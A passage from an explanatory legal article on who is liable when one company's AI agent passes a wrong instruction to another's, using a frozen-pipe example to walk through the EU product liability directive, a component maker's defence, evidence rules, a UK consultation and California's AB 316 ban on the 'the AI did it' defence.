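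Under the directive, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Liability doesn't depend on carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

None of the Lyon bookings would qualify. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data if the property or data was not for professional use. It also covers money lost as a result of such damage, but not a purely financial loss such as an overpriced room. The Lyon traveller would have to rely on contract law or another national rule. The EU once planned a separate AI liability law, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

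A different example shows how the directive would work. Suppose company H sells a home assistant whose planner passes heating tasks to a heating agent made by company E. H chose E's agent and built it into the product. While the owner is away in January, the heating stays off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins €8,000 worth of furniture. The table shows whom the owner could claim from.

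| Company | When the owner can claim from it |
|---|---|
| H, which makes the whole product | The product was defective, even if the defect came from E's component |
| E, which makes the component | The component was defective and made the whole product defective |
| The importer or H's authorised representative in the EU | H is based outside the EU |
| A company that stores and ships the product | H is based outside the EU and has neither an importer nor a representative there |
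| A distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace | The owner can't identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

If both H and E are liable, the owner can claim the full €8,000 from either of them. The company that pays may then try to recover money from the other under national law. The owner therefore doesn't need to find out which agent made the mistake, as long as the assistant as a whole was defective. If E has gone bankrupt, H still has to pay the owner in full and probably gets nothing back.

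### A component maker's defence

E can escape liability if it proves that the defect in the assistant is due to the assistant's design or to H's instructions to E. This is close to the *Spearin* rule. Suppose H's written specification required a heating agent that switches everything off whenever the home is empty, and E built one. H's instruction caused the defect, so E has a defence and H must pay. If H had specified a minimum of 8°C and E's agent let the temperature fall below it, E would not have this defence.

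The defence covers instructions from one manufacturer to another, typically during development, so it may not extend to a handoff between agents. If the specification was sound but H's planner mistakenly sent the heating agent the message "heating off until March", that message is not obviously an instruction from H to E, because one program wrote it to another while running.

E could also argue that the planner's mistake was a flaw in the design of H's product, which the same defence covers. Or it could argue that its own agent wasn't defective, because it did what a heating agent should do with a clear command.

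H could reply that a safe heating agent never lets pipes freeze, whatever message it receives. The European Union's directive gives this reply some support, because it requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects on a product of other products that people will use with it, including connected ones. Wrong messages from a language-model planner are foreseeable. The maker of a receiving agent could therefore be liable if the agent carries out a dangerous instruction without question, much as a builder would be under the exception in *Ryan*.

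Makers who sell a checker as a separate product have even less excuse when it misses an error. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. If the owner had bought a separate program to guard against frozen pipes and it had approved "heating off until March", its maker could hardly defend itself by saying that the planner made the mistake first.

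H and E can't use a contract between themselves to limit what they owe the owner. They can agree on which of them ultimately bears the loss, though national law governs those claims. The directive also lets H waive its right to recover money from E if E is a small company that supplies software. Two companies whose agents deal with each other regularly would do well to agree in advance who pays for a wrong instruction and what a recipient must do when it notices one. Companies whose agents find each other on the open internet may have no such agreement, and H may have had no control over which heating agent its planner contacted. E's agent might then count as a separate product instead of a component, in which case E couldn't use the component maker's defence.

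### Proof, and the user's own mistakes

The rules on evidence give companies a reason to keep good records. If the owner presents a plausible claim, a court can order H and E to disclose relevant evidence. If a company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the owner shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because of technical complexity. A dispute about which of two language models misinterpreted the other's message seems very likely to involve such difficulty.

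E must prove its own defence, so it needs a copy of the specification it received. A log of only its agent's outputs would not help much.

A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what a liable company owes the injured person, but the injured person's own fault can. If the owner had typed "heating off until March" and forgotten about the pipes, a court could reduce or refuse compensation. The same applies if the fault lies with a person the owner is responsible for. The owner's own AI agent isn't a person, so its error would presumably count against the owner only if the owner had been careless in setting it up or relying on it.

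The UK may follow the same route. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on treating software and AI as products. Its final report is due in late 2027, and UK law has not changed yet.

### "The AI did it"

California has instead ruled out a single defence. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell calls the measure "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

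AB 316 prevents a company from using the excuse as a legal defence. Without the law, the excuse would appeal to jurors who, like the participants in the blame experiments, put most of the blame on whoever made the harmful choice.

California's *AB 316* doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so a person who sues still needs grounds for a claim, such as negligence. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, everyone in the state was already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

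Defendants may still present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", so companies can still dispute the handoff in court. In case B, the planner's company couldn't argue that the booking agent had acted on its own. It could argue that the booking agent's company had released a product that ignores spending limits. That company couldn't blame its agent's autonomy either, but it could try to show that the planner had never sent the limit.

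AB 316 also leaves defendants their arguments about causation and foreseeability, which may give them a way around the law. A company could concede that its agent's autonomy is no excuse, then argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. It might rely on much the same evidence as an autonomy defense would, since an agent that chooses its own methods is harder to predict. If judges readily accept the foreseeability argument, AB 316 will change little for the most autonomous agents. Judges could instead ask whether the company should have foreseen some serious mistake of this kind, even if it couldn't have predicted the particular one. Under that test, a developer that knows how often its planner drops a price limit would find it hard to argue that another €600 booking was unforeseeable.
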